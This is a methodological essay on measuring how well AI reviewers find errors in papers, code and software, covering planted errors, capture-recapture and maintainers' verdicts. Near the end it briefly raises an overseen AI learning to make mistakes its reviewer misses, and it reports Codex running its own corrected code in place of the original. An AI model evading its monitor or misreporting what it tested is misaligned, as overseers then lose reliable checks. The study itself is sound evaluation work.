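For the clean copies, GPT-4.1 first extracted the definite allegations from each review and dropped the tentative ones. Two AI judges checked allegations about citations against the cited papers, and a third broke ties. Python code recalculated the numbers, Skepthical's own mathematics module checked the equations, and a panel of three AI judges assessed everything else. The possible verdicts were confirmed issue, false positive and ambiguous.

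All twelve reviewers except the two small models had false-positive rates below 9% in astrophysics, and six of the other nine stayed below 10% in machine learning. Flags about mathematics were the least reliable and made up half of all false positives. Most of the extra false positives that the short checklist produced in astrophysics were also about mathematics.

Ambiguous flags count towards the total but not as false, so a false-positive rate of 9% does not mean that precision is 91%. If a detector raised 100 flags and 62 were confirmed, 30 ambiguous and 8 false (invented numbers), its false-positive rate would be 8% and its precision anywhere from 62% to 92%. The rate can also rise when a detector raises fewer false flags, if its total falls faster. With the long instructions, GPT-5.5's false flags on the machine-learning papers fell from 12 to 9, but its rate rose from 9% to 13% because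 its total fell from 131 to 69. The total fell because it made fewer general comments, which are rarely wrong.

The verdicts on clean copies are also less reliable than those on planted errors. When the judges had a record of the planted error, the correlation between any two of them was at least 0.90. For general flags on clean copies, which have no such record, it was between 0.32 and 0.58, and no human checked these verdicts. Skepthical may also have had an advantage, since its mathematics module would tend to confirm flags it had raised itself. Even so, the low rates are good evidence that these detectors do not mostly flag nonexistent problems.

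### Whether planted errors resemble natural ones

Recall on planted errors predicts recall on natural ones only if the two are about equally hard to find. The difficulty of planted errors depends heavily on who makes them and which ones the tester keeps. GPT-5 found 60% of the errors that Bianchi's team planted in their own papers, but only 39.1% of those in FLAWS, Xi and colleagues' benchmark. The two tests also differed in instructions and scoring, so not all of the gap comes from the errors.

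The FLAWS errors were designed to be hard to find. An AI model listed a paper's main claims and altered the text to undermine each one. Xi's team then discarded any error that a fresh run of the same model found. After all the difficulty filters, 39% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors remained and only 7% of GPT-5's. The team kept one error for each paper that compiled, which gave 713 pairs of a paper and an error. GPT-5 found 44% of the errors that Gemini had planted and 31% of its own. A 2025 figure like 39.1% is useful for comparing models on difficult errors, but not for estimating how many mistakes GPT-5 misses in ordinary papers.

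Xi's team used papers accepted at a leading conference to keep natural errors rare. They warn that a model might find a natural error instead of the planted one and get no credit. The limit of ten passages per paper makes this worse, because each natural error reported uses up one of the ten.

Some planted errors are not errors. In checks of 59 papers, annotators accepted 53 of the errors planted by Gemini and 57 of those planted by GPT-5. The rejected ones restated an assumption or limitation that the paper already had. Nguyen's team audited 40 of the errors that AI models had planted for their benchmark and judged 33 (82.5%) valid, two not errors and five ambiguous. Their best detector, OpenAIReview running on GPT-5.5, found 71.6% of the planted errors. If 17.5% of the planted errors were invalid, its recall on the valid ones would be between 66% (if it had flagged every invalid one) and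 87% (if it had flagged none).

Even valid planted errors may come in the wrong proportions. OpenAIReview found 85% of errors in experimental design or analysis, 83% of false claims, 70% of faulty reasoning and 47% of small changes to formulas. With a share $w_t$ of errors of type $t$ and a recall of $r_t$ on that type, overall recall is

$$r = \sum_t w_t\,r_t$$

If 80% of natural errors were slips in formulas and the other types were equally common, OpenAIReview's recall would be about 54%. If slips made up only 20%, it would be 73%. Nobody knows the real proportions, so *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* spread its errors evenly over many categories. Its first batch was so easy to detect that the author replaced it with subtler errors, many of them deletions.

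Nguyen and colleagues also worry that AI models may plant the kinds of errors that AI models notice. Having specialists plant the errors, as in *SciReview*, should reduce this risk. But the *SciReview* rules exclude trivial lookup mistakes and anything that breaks the text's internal coherence, and the benchmark tests errors on several leading models to sort them by difficulty. Natural errors are not selected this way. SPOT's admitted errors, for example, include plain mismatches between text, tables and figures.

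A tester can check how closely planted errors resemble admitted ones by running one detector on both kinds in the same papers and comparing recall within each type and severity. In the invented example, detector A finds 50% of the planted errors and 40% of the admitted ones. With 100 errors of each kind, the margin of error on that ten-point gap is about 14 points, so the planted errors may not be easier to find. A clear gap would show that planted errors are a poor stand-in for admitted ones. Finding no gap would be weaker evidence that they are a good stand-in for real errors in general, because unadmitted errors may be harder to find than either kind.

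### Testing the flawed and clean versions as a pair

A detector can get credit for a planted error it didn't detect. Suppose that six of A's original 500 flags were already on passages where the tester later planted errors, and that the matching rule compares only locations. A's measured recall then rises from 50% to 56%. The tester can correct this by counting a planted error as found only when the matching flag is absent from the clean copy, which brings recall back to 50%.

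Zhang and Beheshti (2026), in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, scored models on pairs of medical notes in English, Chinese and Japanese. Each pair has a correct note and a flawed one that differ by one sentence. For example, the two notes might name different bacteria as the cause of an infection. The model receives one note at a time and classifies it as correct or flawed. The *both-correct rate* is the share of pairs in which the model classifies both notes correctly.

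A model that always answers "error" has a recall of 100% and, with equal numbers of flawed and correct notes, a precision of 50%. The resulting F1 score of 2/3 looks respectable, but the model's both-correct rate is zero. The both-correct rate can never exceed the lower of sensitivity and specificity. Flipping a coin for each note would get both right 25% of the time, and 13 of the 15 models that Zhang and Beheshti tested did worse than that. Many had moderate F1 scores, and the models with the highest F1 scores typically had the lowest both-correct rates.

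In most cases where a model flagged both notes, the evidence it cited from the flawed note included the altered sentence. In these cases, the model found the relevant statement but could not judge whether it was true. The models were open ones with 3 to 70 billion parameters, which a hospital could run itself, so the result does not carry over to the strongest current systems.

Long scientific papers often contain natural errors, so "no error" is often the wrong answer even for the clean copy. Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Tampered ML* by showing a model both versions together and asking which is sounder. Each of their 1,858 pairs consists of a plan for machine-learning experiments, typically about 1,050 words long, and a copy with about 2% of the text altered to introduce a flaw. A natural error in the original plan appears in both versions, so it does not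 affect which one is worse. Human validators judged an estimated 86% of the pairs valid.

Ebadian's team gave credit only if a model chose the original plan in both orders of presentation, so random guessing would score 25%. Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9%. The older Opus 4.6 was right in 66% of single presentations but in both orders for only 43% of pairs, because its choice often depended on which plan came first. Some models preferred a flawed plan because it disclosed its flaw or followed common practice. The team had removed pairs that a panel of models found easy, which lowers the scores. But choosing between two versions is easier than review, where the model has no clean copy for comparison. These scores therefore measure how well a model judges a flaw it is shown, which is only part of recall.

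### Estimating all errors from two detectors' overlap

Evaluators can also estimate the number of missed errors without planting any. Ecologists use *capture-recapture* to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some, mark and release them, and then check what share of a second catch is marked. For errors, one detector makes the first catch and another makes the second.

Let $N$ be the number of real errors in the papers. Detector A finds $n_A$ of them, another detector, D, finds $n_D$, and $m$ are in both lists. If D is no more likely to find an error that A found than one that A missed, then A's share of D's errors should equal its share of all errors:

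$$\frac{m}{n_D} = \frac{n_A}{N} \qquad\text{so}\qquad N = \frac{n_A\,n_D}{m}$$

Suppose that experts confirm 270 distinct errors from A and 200 from D, with 120 in common. The total is then 270 × 200/120 = 450. A found 120 of D's 200 errors, so its recall is 60%. The two detectors together found 350 errors, which leaves about 100 that both missed.

Both lists must contain only confirmed errors, since false flags would inflate $n_A$ and $n_D$. The tester must also match the shared errors correctly. If the tester overlooked 12 of the 120, the estimate would rise to 500. The detectors must also work separately, which rules out pairing A with detector B. B raises every flag that A does, so all of A's errors would be in B's list, and the estimate would wrongly imply that B had found every error.

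A's 40% recall on admitted errors gives a very different total of 270/0.40 = 675. This is the same formula with the authors as the second detector, because they "found" 100 errors, 40 of which A found as well. The planted errors give a third figure:

| Invented numbers: source of the estimate | Recall of A | Real errors | Missed by A | Share admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Overlap with D** | 60% | 450 | 180 | 22% |
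| **Planted errors** | 50% | 540 | 270 | 19% |
| **Admitted errors** | 40% | 675 | 405 | 15% |

The overlap estimate is 450, with a 95% interval of about 412 to 488, and the estimate from admitted errors is 675, with a 95% interval of about 540 to 870. Chance does not explain this gap, so at least one of the assumptions must be wrong, most likely because A and D miss the same errors.

Let $p_A$ and $p_D$ be the detectors' chances of finding a particular error, with bars for averages over all errors. The formula then gives roughly

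$$N \times \frac{\bar{p}_A\,\bar{p}_D}{\overline{p_A p_D}}$$

If the same errors are easy for both detectors, the average of the products is larger than the product of the averages, and the estimate is too low. Suppose there are 675 errors and neither detector can find 225 of them, perhaps because both process only text and those errors are in images. Of the other 450, A finds 60% and D finds 44%, independently. Both find 120, so the formula gives 450, which leaves out the 225 that neither can find.

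Song's 150 planted errors allow capture-recapture to be tested against a known total. In one run, a fresh session of Claude found 56 of the errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common. Capture-recapture therefore estimates the total as 56 × 64/35 ≈ 102, about a third too low. It implies that the two models together missed only 17 errors, when they actually missed 65. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer uncovered few of the errors that both had missed, raising the share found by at least one model from 56.7% to just 58.0%.

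Larger groups of detectors can also all miss the same errors. The systems in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* together caught 93 of the 100 planted errors, and the seven they all missed were deletions. One removed a paper's statement that it reported all measures and exclusions. The overlap between these detectors could not reveal an error that none of them ever reports.

The bias is smaller when detectors work in different ways. In the astrophysics papers of *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Skepthical and Claude Code with long instructions found nearly independent sets of numerical errors. The published rates and correlation imply that they found 36 and 41 of the 45 errors, with 33 in common, which gives an estimated total of 45. For citation errors, the formula gives 42, also out of 45. With all four types pooled, it gives about 155 instead of the true 177, partly because both systems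 find citation errors much harder than numerical ones. Pooling can also make the estimate too high, for example if one detector specializes in proofs and the other in tables, so that they find few of the same errors. Testers should therefore estimate each type of error separately and add up the results.

A tester can measure the bias by first running both detectors on planted errors. In Song's test, the true total was 1.46 times the estimate. If A and D had the same bias, the corrected total in the invented example would rise from 450 to about 660, which is close to the figure from admitted errors. This correction assumes that the detectors share blind spots as much on natural errors as on planted ones.

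Without such a test, 450 is best treated as a minimum, as long as the detectors do not specialize in different kinds of error. Authors may be a more independent second detector than another AI model, because the AI reviewers in the study by Kim and colleagues repeated each other's criticisms far more often than people did. But if authors mostly admit errors that are easy to spot, even 675 is too low, and A misses more than 405 errors.

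## Checking flags by running code and by what owners do next

Some flags can be checked without a panel of judges, either by running code or by seeing whether the owner of the work corrects the mistake. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review* (Farrag, 2026) gives an example of the first kind. Claude Haiku 5.5 reviewed a short function for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers and reported that, given 35 and 21, the function calls itself with 14 and 21, then with 14 and 21 again, and so never reaches an answer. Running the function on 35 and 21 shows within seconds whether this is true.

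### What running the code can settle

Running the original program confirms a flag if an input that the requirement allows produces a forbidden result or a reproducible crash. In mathematics, a single counterexample refutes a general claim. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* reports that the tool built a counterexample to a false claim about linear maps in a paper on dual Banach spaces, while Gemini 3.1 Pro on its own had accepted the claim. A computer can verify every step of a counterexample written in a language such as Lean, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the one in the paper.

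A run that shows no fault is much weaker evidence, because the tests may not include the input that causes it. Many flags about papers, such as an overclaim in an abstract, can't be checked by running code. Running code therefore gives a minimum count of correct flags, and experts have to judge a sample of the rest.

A reviewer can also easily run the wrong program. Farrag let OpenAI's coding agent Codex execute code while it reviewed 300 programs, and it did so in 171 of the reviews. In 168 of those, it first replaced the program with its own corrected version and ran only that. Running the corrected version shows whether the correction works, but not whether the original was broken. Farrag's other reviewers proposed 121 testable fixes for programs that still counted as correct after a careful check of the labels. Of these, 86 passed the tests, even though the programs apparently had nothing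 to fix, and the other 35 failed or did not run.

### A benchmark that never ran its tests

Farrag's November 2026 study repeats an experiment from Jin and Chen's *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers* (2026). Jin and Chen gave AI models a written requirement and a short program and asked whether the program met the requirement. Each requirement had a correct program and a buggy one. They found that models wrongly rejected many correct programs, and rejected even more when the instructions also asked for an explanation and a fix.

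Most of the programs came from Mostly Basic Programming Problems (MBPP), a collection of Python exercises. Each exercise has three assertions, which are lines of code that raise an error if the program's output differs from what is expected. Farrag found that the released checking code defined these assertions but never called them, so any program that loaded would pass. All 533 correct MBPP programs passed, as did 252 buggy ones. When Farrag called the assertions, 507 of the correct programs passed and none of the buggy ones did.

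The other two collections did run their tests, but 35 of 40 buggy programs in one of them still passed those tests. Farrag therefore checked all the programs against the strongest public tests and dropped those whose labels the tests contradicted or could not confirm. Six newer models then reviewed the remaining programs and Java versions of some of them.

Even this audit left many wrong labels. At least one model rejected 135 of the supposedly correct programs when asked for an explanation and a fix. Farrag looked for inputs on which these programs fail and found that 77 were defective. In another 29 cases the requirement was ambiguous, and only 23 programs showed no defect. The remaining six kept their classification from an earlier check. One defective program was supposed to find the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input. For an input of 7 it returned 6, but 6! is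 720, which is not divisible by 7. The example given in the exercise was also wrong.

The share of correct programs that the models rejected depends heavily on which labels define "correct":

| | Verdict only | Verdict, explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| **Jin and Chen's models, released labels** | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| **Farrag's models, released labels** | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| **Farrag's models, audited labels** | 10.6% | 16.0% |
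| **Farrag's models, adjudicated labels** | 3.7% | 5.9% |

The drop between the first two rows comes from newer models and other changes in the set-up, not from better labels. The audited figures also include the Java programs and are averaged differently. The last step is the cleanest comparison because almost all the reviews are the same and mainly the labels differ. If 10% of programs were buggy, the explain-and-fix reviews would have a precision of 41% with the audited labels and 65% with the adjudicated ones.

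The adjudicated rates are probably a little too low because Farrag searched mainly among programs that the models had rejected. The same one-sided rechecking made discrepant analysis misleading in medicine. Some of the accepted programs may also be defective, and removing them would raise the false-rejection rate. The rates also depend on what counts as an error. Some programs fail only at a numeric limit, for example when an integer becomes too large. If these count as correct, the two rates rise to 5.0% and 8.7%.

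The models' fixes helped expose bad labels. A program can run the original and the fix on many generated inputs and report where their outputs differ. Farrag found such differences in 82 cases where a model had rejected a Python program labelled correct. The fix's output was the one that matched the requirement in 57 of them, and the original's in only two. Most of the remaining cases used inputs that the requirement did not allow. This comparison takes little effort, so a tester with hundreds of unmatched flags about code can use it to find the ones that need a closer look.

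### How many reported vulnerabilities maintainers confirm

Security reports are a good source of owners' verdicts because maintainers have to decide whether to fix each alleged vulnerability. The curl project has published several sets of verdicts on AI findings. In May 2026, a report based on Anthropic's Mythos model listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, objected to the word "confirmed" because only the AI had confirmed them. The project accepted one as a vulnerability. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, reports that three of the others were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug.

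In June an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits, presumably using OpenAI's models, gave the curl project a list of 22 issues. About a week later the project was treating one as a confirmed vulnerability, according to Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*. The list covered issues of various severity, so one in 22 does not measure precision. Nor does the share of vulnerabilities among OSS Scanner's 45 November reports, most of which turned out to be ordinary bugs.

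Curl's maintainers confirmed about 5% of all reports, from people and AI together, as vulnerabilities in 2025 and 15% or 16% in spring 2026. Another 43% or so of the 2026 reports described ordinary bugs, according to *curl on OSS-Scanner*, so nearly 60% pointed to some real problem. Nearly all the 2026 reports showed signs of AI assistance, according to a summary of *High-Quality Chaos*. The 2025 figure does not separate good AI tools from bad ones. AISLE, a company that sells AI security analysis, counts 24 curl code changes and five officially recorded vulnerabilities from its system before the bug bounty closed. That account does not give the number of rejected reports, so the system's precision is unknown.

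Anthropic also looks for vulnerabilities in hundreds of other open-source projects. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals, which stood as follows on 2 November 2026:

| | Findings |
|---|---|
| **Candidates found by AI** | 37,966 |
| **Reviewed by outside security firms** | 6,376 |
| **Confirmed by those firms** | 6,009 |
| **Reported to maintainers** | 5,087 |
| **Answered by maintainers** | 3,635 |
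| **Patched** | 629 |

Firms engaged by Anthropic try to reproduce each issue and confirmed 94% of those they reviewed. Maintainers had patched 12% of the findings Anthropic reported to them. Neither percentage measures precision across all 37,966 candidates. The review prioritizes findings that look severe, and Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without the firms' check. The firms also count a bug as confirmed if somebody had already reported it or if the maintainer is unlikely to fix it.

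Owners and outside reviewers often agree that a problem exists but rate it as less severe than the AI did. By May, the firms had assessed 1,752 findings that Mythos rated high or critical. They judged 90.6% real but only 62.4% high or critical, according to Anthropic. Garrity compared findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

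### Why silence is not rejection

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) found it suspicious that maintainers had patched almost none of the reported vulnerabilities. By 22 May they had patched 97 of 1,596, or 6%, according to a copy of the totals posted by Openwall (2026). The number of patches had grown more than sixfold by November, so many of the missing patches were only late. Schneier also complained that Anthropic was withholding the details, which is harder to dismiss because outsiders could not check the firms' verdicts.

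Maintainers may leave a report unanswered because they have not read it. By spring 2026 curl was receiving more than one security report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to Stenberg's *curl up 2026 summary*. An owner may also accept a flag but not act on it. When Stenberg described the OSS Scanner findings, 11 of the reported bugs were still waiting for attention. Other owners fix the fault without replying or issuing an advisory, so a tester who looks only for public notices will miss those admissions.

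Agreement can be misleading too. Anthropic's "acknowledged" category covers every report a maintainer has responded to, whatever the response. A developer may accept a review comment because a harmless edit takes less time than an argument, or thank a colleague out of politeness. One OSS Scanner report on curl had the problem backwards, and its proposed patch would have created the vulnerability the report described. If a hurried maintainer had merged that patch, a tester counting merged fixes would have scored the flag as correct.

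The most convincing response from an owner is a fix with a test that fails on the old version and passes on the new one. For a paper, it is a correction that describes the error. A reply of "thanks, fixed" is weaker evidence, and an accepted comment with no explanation is weaker still. The labels in benchmarks such as CR-Bench-v2 are bugs that developers later fixed, so their reliability also depends on how strong this evidence is.

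Suppose the tester in the invented example sends all 460 unmatched flags to the papers' authors. The authors admit 100 mistakes, reject 60 flags with a reason and do not reply about the other 300. True precision would be 28% (140/500) if all 300 unanswered flags were wrong and 88% (440/500) if they were all right. It would be about 66% if the unanswered flags were right as often as the answered ones, but that estimate is too high if authors are more likely to reply when a flag is plainly right.

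It is better to have experts judge a random sample of the flags that got no reply. If they judge 60 and confirm 26, then

$$\text{true precision} \approx \frac{40 + 100 + 300\times\frac{26}{60}}{500} = \frac{270}{500} = 54\%$$

The margin of error is about 7 points, slightly smaller than the 8 points from having experts judge 92 of the 460 flags, so using the authors' replies saves the experts some work. But this calculation assumes every reply is correct, and authors often defend their published claims, so the experts should also check some of the rejections and admissions.

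### A forward test

A tester can also record the flags, wait, and count how many of the mistakes owners later admit. The tester decides in advance how long to wait, what counts as an admission and when a correction matches a flag. To prove that nobody rewrote the flags afterwards, the tester publishes a *hash* of each one. This is a short code that a computer calculates from a text. Finding a different text with the same code is practically impossible, so the hash fixes the wording without revealing it. (A few random characters in the text stop others from guessing a short flag.)

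Suppose the tester seals the 460 unmatched flags instead of sending them out. Over the next two years, the authors admit 50 more errors in the 100 papers, and 20 of these match a sealed flag.

| Invented numbers | At the start | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| **Flags matching an admitted error** | 40 | 60 |
| **Minimum precision** | 8% | 12% |
| **Recall on errors admitted after the flags** | not known | 20/50 = 40% |

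The minimum of 12% is below the 18% break-even point, so the test has not shown that the detector is worth using. A longer wait would help, since publishers can take years to settle a reported concern. The recall figure is more useful because no one had admitted these 50 errors when the detector checked the papers, so it cannot have relied on memorized retractions to find them. The detector may still do worse on errors that nobody admits.

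Recall is meaningful only if authors don't see the flags. Authors who receive a list of alleged mistakes will admit more of the mistakes on it, which makes the detector appear to have found a larger share. But withholding a flag about a security hole or a wrong drug dose for two years would be irresponsible, so the tester should report dangerous flags at once and analyse them separately.

Anthropic's disclosure ledger is close to a working forward test. In November it held 7,349 hashes, and Anthropic publishes the details behind each hash when its disclosure period ends. The dates are less reliable than the contents because they come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash first appeared. When Garrity examined the ledger about five months into the project, Anthropic had updated it only twice, both times in bulk.

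Garrity found 18 revealed vulnerabilities that maintainers had patched before Anthropic told them. These are especially good confirmations, because the maintainers could not have been agreeing with a report out of politeness before they received it. Garrity also doubts Anthropic's confirmation rate, which was 91.4% at the time, because the ledger had more withdrawn or duplicate findings (247) than fixed ones (202). This comparison is weak, since about 2,100 other reports had no outcome yet.

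Results should be grouped by the date of the flag. The share of Anthropic's reports that had been patched rose from 6% in May to 12% in November, but more than two thirds of the reports counted in November had been added since May. The patch rate for the older reports could therefore be considerably higher than 12%. A fairer figure would be the share of reports patched within six months of being made.

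### The FrontierMath audit

In 2026 the research organization Epoch AI used AI to look for mistakes in its own benchmark, FrontierMath, a set of 350 very hard mathematics problems with known answers. On 11 May, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A corrected version followed on 12 June, after human review. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists the changes:

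| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 (hardest) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original problems** | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| **Corrected** | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| **Removed** | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| **Share corrected or removed** | 43% | 38% | 42% |

Epoch had no obvious reason to exaggerate the faults in its own product, so the 147 changes are strong evidence that the benchmark had many real errors. They do not show how precise the AI-assisted review was, because Epoch did not state in its notices how many flags the human reviewers confirmed. The closest it came was writing in May that "We believe most are valid flags." By then about 117 problems, a third of the 350, had been flagged. Even if all of those flags were right, at least 30 of the changed problems were not among those 117.

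Earlier checks had found far fewer errors. Digital Applied (2026), a technology site, reports that early human reviews estimated errors in about one problem in 20. The reference site systems-analysis.ru describes a second review of 35 problems, which found two wrong answers and six cases with missing assumptions. Two in 35 is about 6%, but the share is 23% if missing assumptions also count as errors and all eight faults were in different problems. The estimates may therefore differ partly because reviewers disagreed about what counts as an error. But 23% is still well below 42%, so human reviewers had probably missed many faults.

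Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that AI models scored higher on the corrected benchmark and ranked in a similar order. Presumably, some answers previously marked wrong had been right. However, the higher scores do not independently prove that the corrections are sound, because AI helped choose which problems people should re-examine.

A smaller audit does allow a rough count by flag. Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks in Leipzig*, collected research-level mathematics questions from 49 mathematicians. An AI-assisted review flagged 16 potential mathematical issues, and the organizers emailed the contributors whose questions were flagged. The contributors revised 12 questions, and the organizers removed three. If each change answered a different flag, 15 of the 16 flags led to a change. Most of the revisions were minor, though, and a contributor might reword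 a sound question to avoid confusion. The review also missed some errors. Contributors later corrected four more answers after seeing models' answers, and three of the corrected answers matched the one GPT-5.5 Pro had given.

### Surveys of authors who received AI feedback

Google offered its Paper Assistant Tool to authors before the 2026 submission deadlines of STOC, a conference on theoretical computer science, and ICML, one on machine learning. Only the authors received the feedback. They could therefore admit a mistake without embarrassment, which is much harder after publication. The Google team's paper reports these survey results:

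| | STOC (124 responses) | ICML (733 responses) |
|---|---|---|
| **Would use the tool again** | 97% | 92.1% |
| **Feedback very or mostly helpful** | 92.7% | 90.7% |
| **Feedback mostly or all grounded in fact** | 55.8% | 64.8% |
| **Found a theory gap that took over an hour to fix** | 11.6% | 35.4% |

At least nine in ten respondents found the feedback helpful, but only 64.8% thought it was mostly factual. Many authors evidently did not mind sorting through false flags to find a useful one, so a tester who treated helpfulness as precision would overrate the tool. The 64.8% doesn't measure precision either, because it is a share of respondents rather than flags, and a "mostly grounded" report could have 60% or 95% of its flags right. Authors often complained about false claims that a proof was wrong.

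The respondents were also self-selected. *Gemini-backed Paper Assistant Tool provides automated feedback for theoretical computer scientists* (Cohen-Addad and Woodruff, 2025) reports that at STOC, authors opted in for more than 80% of submitted papers, but only a little over 100 people answered the survey, and the published results cover only those who agreed to publication. At ICML, the tool reviewed about 4,500 papers, and the survey was open for one week. If the 733 responses each concern a different paper, the share of all papers with mostly grounded feedback could be from 11% to 94%. Authors who had just fixed a serious mistake, or who were annoyed by false alarms, may have been especially keen to reply.

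The two published accounts of the ICML survey also differ. *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program* (Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, 2026) reports 869 responses, with 73.3% finding the feedback very or mostly helpful. The corresponding figures in the paper are 733 and 90.7%. Neither account explains the difference. According to the retrospective, the 35.4% is a share of respondents whose papers contained theory, not of all respondents.

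A better survey would pick three flags at random from each report and ask the author to mark each as right, wrong or unclear and explain why. The conference could then have experts judge a sample of flags from authors who did not answer, as in the invented example.

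## What the scores justify saying about AI oversight

"The detector works" can mean several things, because authors can find a tool helpful even when many of its flags are false. Four meanings are common, and each needs a different measurement.

| Claim | What a tester has to measure | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| **It finds known errors** | recall on admitted or planted errors | 40% of admitted, 50% of planted |
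| **Most of its flags are right** | verdicts on a random sample of flags, corrected for the judges' mistakes | 54%, or 47% after correction |
| **It saves its reader time** | time taken and errors missed, with and without the detector | not measured |
| **It can oversee work that its human judges could not check themselves** | judges' accuracy with and without the detector, on work where someone else knows the answer | not measured |

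In the example, the scores clearly support only the claim about known errors. The corrected precision is just under half, with a range of roughly 31% to 63%, so we can't yet say that most flags are right. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026), a study of AI code review, reports only what it measured, which is how many known defects the reviewers recovered, and gives no precision figure.

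### Does low apparent precision mean that AI cannot verify research?

The best argument for this conclusion is that o3 missed about four fifths of the author-admitted errors in SPOT. Unlike low precision, this result cannot be explained by missing labels. Models also often fail at easier tasks, such as telling a sound research plan from a flawed copy in the tests by Ebadian and colleagues. The team consider even those results optimistic, because a real proposal can have several interacting weaknesses.

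Low apparent precision adds little to this argument, because nobody has shown that the unmatched flags are false. Even lists that experts compile on purpose have gaps. *CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) used a list of 136 issues in 50 code changes and found 41 further concerns that were missing from the list but that at least three independent families of review tools had raised. Repeated searches of the same changes kept finding real issues that earlier searches had missed. Some of the 41 may be false, since several tools can make the same mistake. Even so, a list of admitted errors probably has larger gaps than this one.

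The recall results also apply only to the models tested, and o3's is already out of date. The SPOT result justifies saying that o3 missed 79% of these admitted errors, but not that AI cannot verify research.

### Does high adjudicated precision make AI a reliable overseer?

The optimistic argument is that it makes little sense to reject a detector for being imperfect if people already miss a lot. It starts from results such as the 83% of flags that Bianchi's team confirmed, and adds that people are often worse at finding errors. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tests an AI assistant that helps people review court rulings against defendants who did not respond to a lawsuit. Unassisted people did worse than the assistant on every requirement they had to check. People with the assistant caught most of its mistakes, and on most requirements they did better than the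 assistant alone.

However, precision does not count missed errors. In *PaperCritic*, Ryu, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to criticize machine-learning papers. The full version had a precision of 47% and covered 51% of the serious concerns on a reference list. A version trained for precision alone reached 65% but covered only 10% of the concerns, so someone comparing only precision would choose the version that missed far more of them.

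People rely on an AI overseer when it reports no error as well as when it reports one. Suppose that 10 of 100 papers contain a fatal error, and that a detector flags five of those papers and no others. Its precision is 100%, but five of the 95 papers it passes are fatally flawed, so a clean report only cuts the risk of a fatal error from 10% to about 5%.

A detector can also score well on average but poorly in one area, such as mathematics in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*. It may never report some kinds of error. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates checks on payments in the main US food-aid programme. Even if AI caught every error of the types it can detect, 21 jurisdictions would reach their target with AI-only review, compared with 27 if people also reviewed cases the AI did not flag.

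If the overseen work comes from another AI system, that system may also learn to make mistakes that the detector misses. At OpenAI, the same underlying model writes and reviews code, and Trębacz and colleagues say they have no clean way to measure whether it learns to avoid its own checks. Instead, they compare how people respond to its review comments. People changed the code after 46% of its comments on code written entirely by the AI and 53% of its comments on human-written code. The similar rates are mildly reassuring about the comments it makes, but they cannot reveal bugs that the model missed both when writing and when reviewing.

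### What it costs to read the flags

In the invented example, 270 of the 500 flags are real. If a quarter of those matter, there are about 68 consequential errors, or one for about every seven flags. As in the earlier calculations, suppose each flag takes an hour to check and each false one wastes another hour. The full list then takes 500 + 230 = 730 hours, or about 11 hours per consequential error.

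This is cheap if the error would have misled a clinical trial, and expensive if it would have cost someone an afternoon. The earlier break-even point of 18% assumed that every correct flag saves ten hours. If only a quarter of them do and the rest save nothing, a detector with precision $p$ breaks even when

$$\frac{p}{4}\times 10 = 1 + (1-p) \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{2}{3.5} \approx 57\%$$

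The example's 54% was well above the old threshold but is slightly below this one. So whether to use the detector depends at least as much on how many of its correct flags matter as on its precision.

Checking each item may take much less than an hour. The scientists in the study by Kim and colleagues took about seven minutes per verdict. At that speed, and if false flags took no extra time, checking the whole list would take 58 hours, or 52 minutes per consequential error.

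Ranking the flags also saves time. In Bianchi's study, a reader who checked every sampled flag would read 3.7 flags per substantive mistake. Reading only the flags that the checker rated substantive would reduce this to 1.2, but the reader would miss 28% of those mistakes. A tester can measure this trade-off by fixing the amount of reading. *PremiseCheck* (2026) does so for a system that looks for factual errors in peer reviews. If a conference official read the three comments ranked most suspicious for each paper, they would find an error for 40% of the papers whose reviews contain one, compared with 29% using a simpler method based on GPT-5.5.

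These figures hold only if readers can tell which flags are false. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked the output of an AI system that rates teaching videos. They disagreed with 51% of the false positives that the researchers had planted and with 10% of the correct outputs. Readers who rejected flags at those rates would accept 243 of the 270 real flags in the invented example and about 113 of the 230 false ones, so only 68% of the flags they acted on would be right.

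### Measuring time saved

Showing that a detector saves time requires a comparison with people working without it, and the comparison has to include the mistakes they let through. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, combines the two in a break-even cost. Let $T_0$ and $T_1$ be the average time per task without and with the tool, and $D_0$ and $D_1$ the shares of finished tasks that still contain a defect. If the tool saves time but lets more defects through, it is worth using only when a missed defect costs less than

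$$\frac{T_0 - T_1}{D_1 - D_0}$$

Suppose that referees take ten hours per paper without the detector and eight hours with it, but miss a serious error in four more papers out of every 100 because they trust the detector when it reports no errors. Using the detector then loses time overall if each additional missed error wastes more than 2/0.04, or 50, hours, even though every referee finishes sooner.

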